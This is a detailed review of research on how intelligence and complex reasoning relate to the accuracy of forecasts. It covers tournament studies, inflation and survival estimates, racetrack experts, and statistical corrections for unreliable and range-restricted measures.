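People can also generate the opposing view themselves. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* tested a method in which people estimate a quantity, estimate it again as someone they often disagree with would, and average the two. For example, if the right answer is 30% and a person guesses 20% and then 22%, the average is 21%. If they instead make the second guess as a disagreeing friend and say 44%, the average is 32%, which is much closer. Imagining a friend they usually agree with helped no more than guessing again, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

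Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020), in *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, report that the method does much worse when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%, which is a drawback for forecasting. If the right answer is 2%, the first guess is 5%, and the second guess, made from the perspective of a friend who disagrees, is 25%, the average is 15%. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found no gain in accuracy, and later experiments found that the method helps with difficult questions but hurts with easy ones.

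Researchers had a similar dispute over an earlier method, in which people look for reasons why their first estimate could be wrong before making a second. Herzog (2013) defends the finding that this improves the average of the two estimates more than just guessing again. White and Antonakis reanalyzed the same data with another measure of accuracy and concluded that telling people to do this isn't needed, though both sides agree that averaging two guesses helps.

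### When complex reasoning should help

Whether a more complex argument improves a forecast depends partly on whether the forecaster was overconfident. If someone says 95% when the evidence supports 80%, their expected Brier score is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 worse than if they had said 80%. Thinking about the other side removes that difference if it brings them down to 80%. But if the evidence supports 95%, the same 15-point move worsens their expected score by 0.045.

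Weighing opposing considerations should help on average, because overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in political forecasting. This fits the results of Tetlock and Kim and the link between dialectical complexity and accuracy in tournaments. It should help least when the answer is nearly certain. For example, if a question about whether a stable government will fall closes in three days, spending an hour considering possible coups is more likely to make the forecast worse than better.

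Accountable students in the dilution experiment made better use of facts that bore on the prediction but were more easily misled by facts that didn't. Complex reasoning should therefore help when a forecaster has several informative pieces of evidence that point in different directions, such as loyal generals and an empty treasury. It should hurt when the forecaster has one good predictor, such as a base rate from similar past cases, and a lot of vivid but uninformative news.

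Forecasters can get more of the benefit by checking whether each fact is more likely under one outcome than another before weighing it, much as in the urn problems. A president's cheerful television interview should probably not change the forecast, since presidents give such interviews in good times and bad.

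## Intelligence and complexity in other forecasting tasks

People also make forecasts outside tournaments, such as when they plan for retirement or guess how fast prices will rise. In studies of older people in England and of Finnish men, those who scored higher on intelligence tests made smaller errors. The English study also included genetic evidence intended to show that intelligence is a cause. In a much smaller and disputed study of racetrack regulars, skill at predicting the odds was associated with complex reasoning but not with IQ. Almost nothing is known about how either trait relates to accuracy in forecasts made decades ahead.

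### Predicting one's own survival

The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing repeatedly asks people aged 50 and over to estimate, from 0 to 100, their chance of living to a certain age. According to *Anticipated Survival and Health Behaviours in Older English Adults*, that age is 75 for participants up to 65, 85 for those aged 70 to 74, and 100 for those aged 85 or more.

Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, compared 3,946 participants' estimates of their chances of living to a certain age with the probabilities for people of their age and sex in official life tables. For example, if a 72-year-old woman gave herself a 50% chance of reaching 85 and the tables gave 62%, her error would be 12 percentage points. The average error, ignoring direction, was 18 points.

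Dawson compared people's estimates of their chance of living to 85 with the probabilities in life tables, whereas a Brier score would compare them with who actually survived. Using life tables removes luck from the measure, but it also treats people as wrong when they correctly account for something the tables leave out. A heavy smoker with heart disease, for example, is right to expect a below-average chance. Dawson therefore adjusted the errors for age, smoking, drinking, health and the ages at which people's parents died.

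He also adjusted for the age in the question. Answers about reaching 100 were about 50 points higher, relative to the tables, than answers about reaching 75, and the adjustment mostly removes errors like this that a whole age group shares. The adjusted figures therefore partly measure how far someone strays from the typical answer of similar people, much like a score based on agreement with the crowd.

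The IQ score combined 12 short tasks. The number series and arithmetic tasks resemble the tests that tournament forecasters took, but others involved learning a list of words, naming objects or crossing out letters. The score is therefore closer to general mental ability in later life than to fluid intelligence.

ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* reports predicted errors of 26.37 points for people two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12.13 points for people two standard deviations above it. This twofold gap implies that errors shrink by about 18% for each standard deviation of IQ, which matches Dawson's estimate from genetic data. His estimates from test scores are only about 7% to 11%, depending on the direction of the error and whether he controls for education and wealth. At 10% per standard deviation, the two groups' errors would be roughly 22 and 15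 points.

Less intelligent people were more wrong about their survival in both directions, overestimating and underestimating it. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next (Dolan, *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, 2025). Dawson had expected them to be too optimistic, and his earlier study had linked low cognitive ability to excessive optimism about money (PsyPost, *Financial optimism linked to lower cognitive ability*, 2023).

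Some of the difference in accuracy between people with higher and lower IQ scores may come from how they use percentages. Many participants gave round answers such as 50%, which can mean "I have no idea" rather than "one in two". When Dawson controlled for answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100, each additional standard deviation of tested IQ was still associated with about 7% to 8% less error. The difference might be smaller among tournament forecasters, who use probabilities every week.

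Dawson told Dolan that he sees no reason the result wouldn't hold for younger people or other kinds of probability, but has no evidence that it does.

### What the genetic evidence assumes

Older people with high test scores differ from others in many ways that could affect their judgment, including schooling, wealth and family background. To avoid this problem, Dawson used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. A child receives a random half of each parent's variants, and later events can't change them.

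The method starts with a polygenic score, which adds up the small associations of many gene variants with IQ. Dawson then estimated how much people's errors fall as this score rises, and scaled the result by how strongly the score predicts tested IQ. Suppose people whose genetic score is one standard deviation higher have IQs 0.3 standard deviations higher, and make errors 6% smaller. If the genes affect errors only through IQ, a full standard deviation of IQ must reduce errors by about 6%/0.3 = 20%. (The 0.3 is realistic. Oxley, Wilding and von Stumm (2024), in *DNA and IQ*, cite an estimate that such scores account for 9.9% of the variance in IQ, which is a correlation of about 0.31.)

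The argument depends on three assumptions:

- The genetic score must predict IQ, which it does, though not strongly.
- The score must have nothing to do with other causes of forecasting errors, such as growing up in an educated home.
- The genes must affect errors only by way of IQ, and not, for example, through health or persistence.

A weak genetic score makes violations of the last two assumptions more serious. If one of the six percentage points in the example came from genes that make people more persistent, the true effect of IQ would be 5%/0.3, or about 17%. Dividing by 0.3 more than triples any such mistake.

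The second assumption is doubtful because chance determines only how variants are distributed within a family. Different families have different variants to pass on, and parents who pass on variants associated with high IQ may also provide more books and better schools. Burt (2023), in *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science*, raises this objection to the use of genetic scores in general. Dawson controlled for the parents' education and the main carer's occupation, and the estimate barely changed.

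Comparing siblings is a better test, because they share a home and differ in their genes by chance. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a new genetic score for IQ kept about 88% of its predictive power between siblings, in one sample of 4,642 pairs and another of 736. This supports the link between genes and IQ, although the algorithm behind the score is unpublished. Nobody seems to have compared siblings' forecasting errors.

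The third assumption is especially problematic when people forecast their own survival, because genes associated with intelligence are also associated with a long life. PsyPost's *Scientists report the first molecular evidence* describes a genetic correlation of 0.35 between childhood intelligence and parents' lifespan. The participants underestimated their survival on average, so those who rightly expected to live longer would have given higher answers, which would have been closer to the tables even if their judgment was no better.

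A longer life expectancy can't account for the result on its own. If it did, people with higher genetic scores should also have overestimated their survival more when they were too optimistic. Their errors were smaller in both directions, and the reduction was slightly larger for the optimistic errors.

A bigger problem is that the genetic estimate is about twice as large as the one from test scores. Noise in the tests would produce a gap in this direction, because it weakens the association with test scores but not the genetic estimate. But to explain the whole gap, about half of the variance in the IQ scores would have to be noise, which is a lot for 12 tasks that many people took more than once. The genes may also reflect ability over a lifetime, while tests taken at 67 partly reflect aging. But some of the gap could easily come from genes that improve people's answers through something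 other than intelligence.

Dawson's analysis of a second genetic score, for educational attainment, supports this suspicion. People with higher scores also made smaller errors, and around four-fifths of the link remained when he compared people with the same tested IQ. Genes that help people stay in school seem to affect their answers in ways that the IQ tests didn't capture.

Dawson's study is the best evidence that intelligence causes people to judge probabilities more accurately, since nobody can assign intelligence at random. The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain. The estimate of 7% to 11% from test scores is probably more reliable than the genetic estimate of 18%.

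### Finnish men and inflation

Finland drafts its men, and almost all of them take a 120-question intelligence test at age 19 or 20. They have a reason to try, because good scores can lead to officer training. D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues (2019), in *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*, matched these results with a monthly survey that asked how much consumer prices would change over the next 12 months. They compared each of the resulting 27,568 forecasts, from 2001 to 2015, with actual inflation a year later.

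The army sorts scores into nine groups, with about 4% of men in the lowest and 4% in the highest.

| | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 4.4 | 2 |
| Forecasts that were multiples of 5 | 65% | 35% |
| Forecasts above 5% or below −5% | 20% | 7% |

Even the most intelligent men forecast inflation badly. Inflation averaged only 1.66% over the period, so a man who always answered "zero" would have missed by not much more than 1.66 points on average, and would probably have beaten them.

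Most of the improvement came at the lower end. Average error fell by 1.8 points from the bottom group to the middle group, whose error averaged about 2.6 points, and by only 0.6 points from the middle group to the top. If forecasting in tournaments follows the same curve, the modest correlations among the Good Judgment Project's (GJP) volunteers are less surprising, since few of them can have come from the lower half of the population.

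The gap is much smaller after controls. Comparing the top four groups with the bottom five, and allowing for age, income, education, family situation and the month of the survey, the more intelligent men's errors were 0.24 points smaller. That is about a tenth of the middle group's error. (In the abstract of the published article, D'Acunto and colleagues write that high-IQ men's errors were 50% lower than other men's. In the working paper, a gap of that size separates the highest group from the lowest.)

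Intelligence mattered less among educated men. The difference was 0.12 points among college graduates and 0.28 among other men. It was also smaller among men with degrees in fields such as economics, business or law than among others (0.15 points against 0.26). D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that understanding basic economics can partly substitute for ability. The GJP forecasters all had degrees, which is another reason to expect weak correlations between intelligence and accuracy among them.

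D'Acunto and colleagues compared the three parts of the army's test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much smaller the errors were for men with above-average scores.

| Part of the test | On its own | With the other two parts held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Verbal | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Visuospatial | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The visuospatial part, which is probably the closest to Raven's matrices, added almost no predictive power beyond the other two parts. This agrees with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where numerical tests predicted accuracy at least as well as matrix puzzles did. In Finland, verbal ability mattered nearly as much as arithmetic, perhaps because people have to follow the news to know how prices are changing.

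Between 1995 and 1999 the survey covered the same men every six months, so D'Acunto and colleagues could also see how they revised their forecasts. Forecasts were modestly related to those from six months earlier among men who scored in the upper half of the test (a coefficient of 0.23), but practically unrelated among men in the lower half (0.03).

Both groups revised too much. When a man in the more intelligent half raised his forecast by one point, about three-quarters of the increase turned out to be unwarranted (0.76), compared with about half in the less intelligent half (0.52). The less intelligent men probably weren't better at revising. Someone who gave a new random answer in every interview would produce a figure of 0.5, because on average half of the change between two random answers comes from the error in the second one, and the less intelligent men's answers are close to that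 pattern. The more intelligent men seem to have reacted to real news about inflation, but too strongly. In tournaments, people who update more often are more accurate, but they are scored on their answers, so they have a reason to check them.

### Forecasting a series of numbers

More intelligent men might forecast inflation better because they know more about it, or because they reason better about uncertain quantities. To separate these explanations, D'Acunto and colleagues recruited 1,000 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered the three Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) problems, reworded so that nobody could look up the answers, and four puzzles about logic and number patterns. The researchers classed those who got at least five of the seven right as high scorers.

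High scorers knew more about inflation, answering 4.82 of six true-false questions correctly against 4.05. But they also did better on a task that required no knowledge. People saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next one, 15 times in a row, seeing the true value after each attempt. Each value was 0.9 times the one before, plus a random number averaging zero, so if the last value was 50, the best forecast was 45.

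Everyone forecast two such series. The random part had a standard deviation of 5 in the stable series and 20 in the volatile one, so even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 4 points on average in the first and 16 in the second. The gap between high and low scorers was clearest in the stable series, which makes sense because a bad guess about how far the series will drift back is easier to see when there is less noise.

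The task gives fairly clean evidence that reasoning ability helps people forecast even when there is no subject knowledge to draw on. It doesn't isolate cognitive reflection, because four of the seven items weren't from the CRT. The workers also earned only $0.05 for each correct puzzle, and those who were careful with the puzzles were probably careful with the series too.

### Experts at the racetrack

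In 1986 the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker published *A Day at the Races*, the best-known evidence against a link between intelligence and forecasting skill. They studied 30 men who went to the races regularly, and classed 14 as experts and 16 as non-experts by how well each man predicted a horse's odds at the start of the race. All 30 took an IQ test and judged 10 real races and 50 invented ones.

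IQ was unrelated to skill, but the experts stood out for how they combined information. Ceci and Liker inferred this by working out statistically which facts about a horse influenced the men's judgments. The experts considered many facts at once, and some facts changed how much weight they gave to others. For example, a slow time in the last race might count for little if the horse had been stuck behind others on the outside of the track. Some men with low IQs reasoned this way, while some with high IQs didn't.

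The reasoning that Ceci and Liker measured resembles integration in the sense of integrative complexity, where a person sees that the effect of one thing depends on another. Coders of integrative complexity, though, score what people write, so they can miss complex reasoning that a person can't put into words. Ceci and Liker's method can detect such reasoning, and it doesn't reward people for sounding balanced.

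The psychologists Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry argued in a 1988 critique that such a small sample, with measures of uncertain reliability, couldn't support the conclusion that IQ was unrelated to skill. Ceci and Liker replied in the same journal and stood by their finding.

The objection about sample size is strong. With 30 people, an observed correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.36 either way. If the true correlation were 0.22, as it was in the GJP, a study of this size would have about a one in five chance of detecting it. Ceci and Liker would have needed around 160 people for an 80% chance. Their result is therefore compatible with the tournament correlations, but it counts against a correlation as strong as 0.6 and against the idea that complex reasoning requires a high IQ.

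Selection could also have hidden a relationship between IQ and betting skill. All the men were committed racegoers, and people with lower IQs may keep going to the track for years mainly if they are good at it, while people with higher IQs may enjoy betting for its own sake. Neuroscience News' *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing* describes a study of Finnish conscripts, among them 15,488 bettors, in which men with higher IQs were more likely to bet, spent more and chose more complex bets. The study did not measure how successful their bets were.

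Predicting the odds is also an unusual kind of forecasting, because at most American tracks the odds depend on how much money the public has bet on each horse. An expert was therefore predicting the crowd's bets, not the winner. The crowd is usually a good judge of which horse will win, but an expert could predict its bets very well without picking winners better than the crowd does. In later experiments by other researchers, experts picked more winning horses than random selection did but made no more money.

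The study might still be right about people with decades of practice at one task. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn conclude in a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, that such knowledge doesn't transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. A racetrack expert meets the same kind of problem thousands of times and learns the result within minutes. Tournament forecasters answer a question about Greek debt one week and bird flu the next, so they have fewer chances to build that kind of skill, and general reasoning should matter more.

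Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, reviewed research on cognitive ability and expertise across a range of fields. They consider the studies of music, sports and chess hard to interpret because of small samples and narrow ranges of ability. The evidence on job performance is much larger and more consistent, and in it ability still predicts performance among people with long experience. This makes it less likely that practice cancels out the advantage of intelligence, though most jobs involve little formal forecasting.

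### Superforecasters on other judgment tasks

If forecasting skill were as specialized as reading a racing program, superforecasters would have no advantage on tasks unlike forecasting. Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested this in 2017 by comparing two standards of good judgment. Correspondence means that judgments match the facts, which the Brier score measures. Coherence means that they fit together logically. For example, it is incoherent to give Assad a 20% chance of falling by June and a 15% chance of falling by December, because a fall by June is also a fall by December.

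Superforecasters, whom the GJP had chosen only for correspondence (accuracy), also did well on tests of coherence (logical consistency). The two skills don't have to go together, since a person's judgments can be consistent but wrong. High fluid intelligence could explain the result because it helps with both kinds of task, but so could the GJP's training in probability, which teaches coherence.

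### Forecasts that look decades ahead

Tournament questions typically close within months, while some of the most important forecasts, such as those about nuclear proliferation or catastrophic risks, cover decades. Fluid intelligence had limited predictive power in the three-year tournament on human welfare in *Predicting progress*, which seems to be the longest study that measured it. The main evidence on integrative complexity is still Tetlock's 2005 book, which included some forecasts that ran for several years.

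Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts, made 25 years ahead. But they compared specialists with generalists, not people with higher and lower scores on fluid intelligence or integrative complexity.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the largest test of forecasts about human extinction and other catastrophes. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. In 2025 the organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a first check of the forecasts on questions that had closed. Progress on AI benchmarks was faster than forecasters had expected, and superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts.

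The tournament that compared superforecasters with experts gives at most an indirect hint about intelligence. The GJP's superforecasters had scored higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests, but many of the experts had doctorates, and nobody knows which group would score higher. The tournament's analyses compare the two groups and relate short-term accuracy to estimates of long-term risk. They don't relate accuracy to intelligence scores or to the complexity of people's written reasons. Researchers could still score the many arguments participants wrote for each other for complexity.

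The next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score on this question will be 1.96 and the experts' 1.66. Otherwise, the scores will be 0.0002 and 0.016. One such surprise would outweigh dozens of ordinary questions, so the forecasters' ranking could depend on very few events.

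That also makes it hard to detect the effect of any trait. Suppose intelligence has a true correlation of 0.30 with long-range skill, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.7, and a handful of closed questions measure skill with a reliability of only 0.2. The expected correlation is then 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.11. Researchers would need around 650 forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting it, almost four times as many as took part in 2022.

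## Comparing the effect sizes across studies

Most studies find a correlation of 0.15 to 0.30 between fluid intelligence and forecasting accuracy, and the correlation for dialectical complexity falls in the same range. The cognitive tasks in the Forecasting Proficiency Test reach a much higher correlation of 0.67, whereas Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, rescored four years of Good Judgment Project (GJP) forecasts and found that most traits were almost unrelated to accuracy. The findings conflict less than these figures suggest, because the studies measured accuracy in different ways among different kinds of people.

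The table lists the main studies, including Atanasov and Himmelstein's (2023) analysis of solo GJP forecasters. HFC stands for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Results are correlations unless the table gives another unit.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Accuracy score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues | 743 GJP volunteers, two years | Raven's matrices | Standardized Brier score | 0.23 |
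| Chang and colleagues | 182 to 348 GJP forecasters a year, four years | Raven's, Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and numeracy added up | Standardized Brier score | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | 409 GJP forecasters working alone | Four ability tests | Standardized Brier score | 0.27 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, 2018 | 326 HFC volunteers | Four intelligence tests | Transformed Brier score, standardized | 0.20 |
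| Himmelstein and colleagues, 2019 | 547 paid HFC workers | Number series | Transformed Brier score, standardized | 0.30 |
| Merkle and colleagues | 1,194 online participants | 20 cognitive scores | S-score for five values | 0.67 |
| Full Forecasting Proficiency Test | Same project | Cognitive tasks and forecasting questions | S-score for five values | 75% of variance |
| Dawson | 3,946 English adults aged 50 and over | 12 cognitive tasks | Distance from life tables | Errors 7% to 11% smaller per standard deviation |
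| D'Acunto and colleagues | Finnish men, 27,568 forecasts | Army intelligence test | Error in forecasting inflation | Errors 0.24 points smaller for the top four of nine groups |
| Ceci and Liker | 30 racegoers | IQ test | Skill at predicting odds | No relationship |
| Tetlock's 2005 book | 284 political experts | Fox or hedgehog questionnaire | Calibration | 0.35 |
| Karvetski and colleagues, 2019 contest | 485 paid workers | Dialectical complexity of rationales | Comparison with the consensus forecast | 0.20 |
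| Karvetski and colleagues, GJP | 1,948 forecaster-years | Dialectical complexity of rationales | Standardized Brier score | 0.28 |

Chance explains some of the spread. A correlation from 743 people has a margin of error of about 0.07, and one from 326 people about 0.11. The correlations for Raven's matrices in the GJP (0.23) and similar puzzles in the HFC (0.15) are therefore compatible with a single true value. The correlations for number series in the two HFC seasons, 0.15 and 0.30, probably aren't (p is about 0.02).

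### What a correlation of 0.23 amounts to

A correlation of 0.23 means that Raven's scores account for about 5% of the variance in accuracy. If you pick two GJP forecasters at random, the one with the higher Raven's score will be the more accurate forecaster about 57% of the time.

Raven's scores had a standard deviation of 2.43 puzzles out of 12, and people's average standardized Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. With a correlation of 0.23, solving two or three more puzzles therefore predicts an average Brier score that is better by 0.23 × 0.29, or about 0.07. The lasting gap between the 100 best and 100 worst early forecasters was 0.54, about eight times as large.

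To express this as a probability, we have to assume how much scores vary. If scores on a typical question have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 0.07 standardized points are worth about 0.03 points on the ordinary Brier scale. The average forecaster scored 0.30, which is the score for giving 61% to the correct answer on a two-answer question. Improving that score by 0.03, to 0.27, would take a forecast of 63%.

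These are averages, and the advantage may be larger among the worst forecasters. Standardized Brier scores ran from −0.57 for the best forecaster to 1.32 for the worst, so the worst was more than twice as far from the average as the best. A test can therefore correlate fairly well with accuracy mostly by identifying bad forecasters.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Researchers correct a correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the test and the accuracy score. For Raven's matrices, this gives 0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88), or about 0.29.

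The reliability of an accuracy score depends heavily on how many questions people answer. In the GJP, lasting differences between people made up about 7% of the variance in scores on a single question (0.29² × 0.88 ≈ 0.074). With 14 questions, the average for the HFC volunteers, that implies a reliability of 14 × 0.074 / (14 × 0.074 + 0.926) ≈ 0.53, which matches the estimate from splitting the volunteers' questions in half. With 100 questions, it implies 0.89. According to the newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

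The correction for the other tests, shown in the table, uses accuracy reliabilities of 0.88 for the GJP, 0.53 for the HFC's first season and 0.70 for its second. Each cell gives the test's reliability, followed by the corrected correlation.

| Test | GJP | HFC 2018 | HFC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's or similar matrices | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.28 | |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.55, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.31 | |
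| Extended Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.70, 0.18 | | |
| Numeracy (different tests in the GJP and HFC) | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.66, 0.41 |
| Number series | | 0.73, 0.24 | 0.77, 0.41 |
| Political knowledge (second-year test in the GJP) | 0.64, 0.27 | 0.44, 0.23 | 0.00, undefined |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.64, 0.26 | 0.24, 0.00 |
| Low need for closure | 0.55, 0.04 | | |
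| Need for cognition | | 0.85, 0.22 | |

After correction, the figure for matrix puzzles is 0.28 or 0.29 in both tournaments, so the apparent decline between them disappears. This match may be partly luck, because the HFC figure that allows for the timing of forecasts corrects to only about 0.18. Himmelstein and colleagues also estimated the tests' reliabilities for the first season from the 1,380 people who signed up but never made a forecast, and who may have taken the tests less seriously.

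The correction works poorly for very unreliable tests. If the true reliability of the GJP's numeracy questions were 0.20 instead of 0.11, the corrected correlation would be 0.21 instead of 0.29. For the short political quiz in the HFC's second season, the formula divides by zero. For open-mindedness in that season, the correction leaves the correlation at zero but widens its margin of error from 0.08 to about 0.20, so the result rules out very little.

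Corrected correlations describe the underlying traits, but an organizer who chooses people by their scores on 12 puzzles can't remove the noise in those scores. The correlation between the scores and forecasters' lasting skill is therefore at most 0.23 / √0.88, or about 0.25.

The correction also helps little with measures of integrative complexity, because the formula does not account for systematic errors, such as a program's tendency to score longer texts higher.

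### Correcting for a select group of forecasters

A correlation shrinks when the people in a study resemble each other on the trait. If *u* is the standard deviation of the trait in the wider population divided by its standard deviation in the sample, and *r* is the observed correlation, the expected correlation in the wider population is

u × r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If the wider population varies 1.5 times as much as the GJP's forecasters did, a correlation of 0.23 among the forecasters corresponds to about 0.33 in that population (0.345 / √1.066).

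The assumed ratio of 1.5 seems too high. The forecasters averaged higher on Raven's matrices than the Toronto students (8.56 against 7.07), but a higher average doesn't have to mean a narrower spread, and Mellers and colleagues don't give the students' standard deviation. A ratio of 1.5 would put it at about 3.6 puzzles, close to the 3.7 one would see if every score from 0 to 12 were equally common, and students' scores surely cluster more than that. The ratio also looks too high for the CRT. The forecasters' standard deviation was 0.97, and 1.5 times that is 1.46, which is almost impossible on a test scored from 0 to 3. Even a group in which half the people got everything right and half got everything wrong would have a standard deviation of only 1.5. The forecasters' Raven's scores also ran from 0 to 12, so the GJP's recruitment can't have filtered out every low scorer.

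Compared with university students, then, 1.5 is too high. A ratio of 1.2 raises 0.23 only to 0.27.

A ratio of 1.5 is more plausible when the comparison is with the general public. Few of the HFC's paid workers had a bachelor's degree, and their corrected correlations were 0.41, compared with 0.29 for Raven's matrices in the GJP. A ratio of about 1.5 would produce that difference, although the tests weren't the same and the workers' more even effort could also explain it.

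The formula assumes that organizers selected people by their test scores, but the GJP selected them by education and by their willingness to sit through two hours of tests. It also assumes that accuracy improves with ability at a constant rate. Among the Finnish men, errors fell much faster in the lower half of the ability range than in the upper half. If that holds for political forecasting, the correlation in the general public would be higher than the formula predicts.

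We can combine both corrections by applying the second to 0.29, if we treat the ratio as one between people's underlying abilities. This gives 0.34 for a ratio of 1.2 and 0.42 for a ratio of 1.5, or 12% to 17% of the variance. These estimates apply to a hypothetical tournament that ordinary people join and take as seriously as the GJP's volunteers did.

### Why the Forecasting Proficiency Test reports larger figures

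The correlation of 0.67 for the cognitive tasks alone is the one to compare with the tournament results, because the 75% for the whole test partly reflects past forecasting performance.

One difference is the number of tests. If *k* tests each have a correlation of *r* with accuracy and of *c* with each other, their average has a correlation with accuracy of

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

The GJP's four intelligence tests had an average correlation of about 0.15 with accuracy and 0.26 with each other. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.23 between the combined tests and accuracy, close to the observed 0.22. With 20 tests of the same quality it predicts 0.28, and no number of tests would take it above 0.30. A longer battery therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.67.

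A long battery may also measure general ability, even if its parts are named for other traits. Yagudin and colleagues describe a test of rational thinking with about 20 parts, on topics from framing to superstition. Its total score correlates 0.695 with a composite of cognitive tests.

The project also recruited more widely than the GJP did. If its participants varied 1.5 times as much in ability as the GJP's forecasters, 0.28 would rise to 0.40. A wider range alone would explain a rise to 0.67 only if they varied about three times as much, which isn't credible.

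Latent variables also explain some of the difference in effect sizes, but only a little. In the pilot study by Merkle and colleagues, a plain average of the test scores did almost as well as a model with a latent variable. Such a model estimates an underlying trait and removes the noise, so its results are naturally larger than raw correlations. This is one reason why traits and background account for 14% of the variance in the HFC model, equivalent to a correlation of 0.37, while the intelligence tests correlate only 0.20 with accuracy.

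The rest of the gap probably comes from the forecasting task. All participants answered the same questions without help from teammates. The questions required five values instead of probabilities, a format that distinguishes between forecasters much more reliably but also lowers the scores of anyone who misreads the instructions. Correlating the cognitive scores with the same participants' probability forecasts would show how much of the gap is due to the format.

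### How the choice of questions affects accuracy

In 2017 Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock argued that researchers had neglected people's choice of questions as a part of forecasting performance.

An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. A forecaster is exactly average on most questions but has a standardized Brier score of −0.30 on the quarter that concern the Middle East, where she used to work. Her average is −0.075 if she answers every question and −0.30 if she answers only those about the Middle East. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the difference is larger than the expected effect of a three-standard-deviation gap in scores on Raven's matrices.

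Choosing questions well may be a skill, and a useful one for an organizer who needs to know whom to ask about what, but it makes it harder to compare accuracy with general ability. In the GJP, the number of questions people answered was unrelated to their Raven's scores (−0.02) and almost unrelated to their accuracy (−0.07), so more intelligent people weren't simply answering fewer questions. Those figures don't show whether more intelligent people chose their questions better.

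Item response models can adjust for which questions a person happened to answer. But Himmelstein and colleagues note that earlier studies using these models included only GJP questions that unusually many people had answered, so the results may not extend to less popular questions. Himmelstein and colleagues kept every HFC question in their analysis.

### How the timing of forecasts affects accuracy

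Scores that ignore timing tend to give similar results. Mellers and colleagues calculated the share of days on which each person's estimate was on the right side of 50%. This share averaged 75%, against 47% for guessing, and correlated 0.89 with the Brier score.

Adjusting for timing changes the rankings more. The HFC's three measures of skill correlated between 0.74 and 0.91, and the traits' correlations with skill varied with the measure used. In the first season, the correlation for open-minded thinking rose from 0.15 to 0.20 when the researchers adjusted for the time left on each question. In the second season, the correlation for numeracy fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Shifts of this size are within the margin of error, but they are as large as many of the differences between tests that researchers try to interpret.

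Schuler and colleagues proposed a time-weighted Brier score. The usual Brier score averages a person's errors from their first forecast until the question closes. Questions get easier as news arrives, so people can improve this score by waiting to forecast. The time-weighted score treats people as purely guessing, which scores 0.5 on a question with two answers, until they make a forecast. It also counts later days more than earlier ones. In the version the researchers recommend, the tenth day has ten times the weight of the first.

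Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Carla says 70% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. Dan waits until the ninth day and says 95%.

| | Usual Brier score | Time-weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Dan | 0.005 | 0.33 |

Dan wins easily on the usual score but loses badly on the new one. Weighting later days more heavily is debatable, since an early warning is usually more useful than a late one. Schuler and colleagues reply that someone who is right early and wrong later was probably lucky, because a skilled forecaster would have kept the right answer.

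Schuler and colleagues applied several scores to 9,694 GJP forecasters and 498 questions, and related each score to 29 variables. Superforecasters beat others by 0.85 standard deviations on the time-weighted score and by about 0.56 on the usual one. Schuler and colleagues count the larger gap in favor of the time-weighted score. But superforecasters were also by far the most active forecasters, so a score that penalizes absence would favor them even if it were no better at measuring judgment. In the researchers' own simulations, the time-weighted score lost its advantage when forecasters' delays were unrelated to their skill.

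Training and teamwork were associated with slightly better results on the usual score but made no difference on any score that accounted for timing. The researchers suggest this is because taking a course and coordinating a team take time.

The associations with traits were tiny on every score. Apart from superforecaster status and the size of people's updates, no significant association was larger than 0.06. The results for open-minded thinking, being a fox or a hedgehog, vocabulary and working memory depended on the score used. Raven's matrices and the CRT aren't among these measures, so their associations were presumably small throughout.

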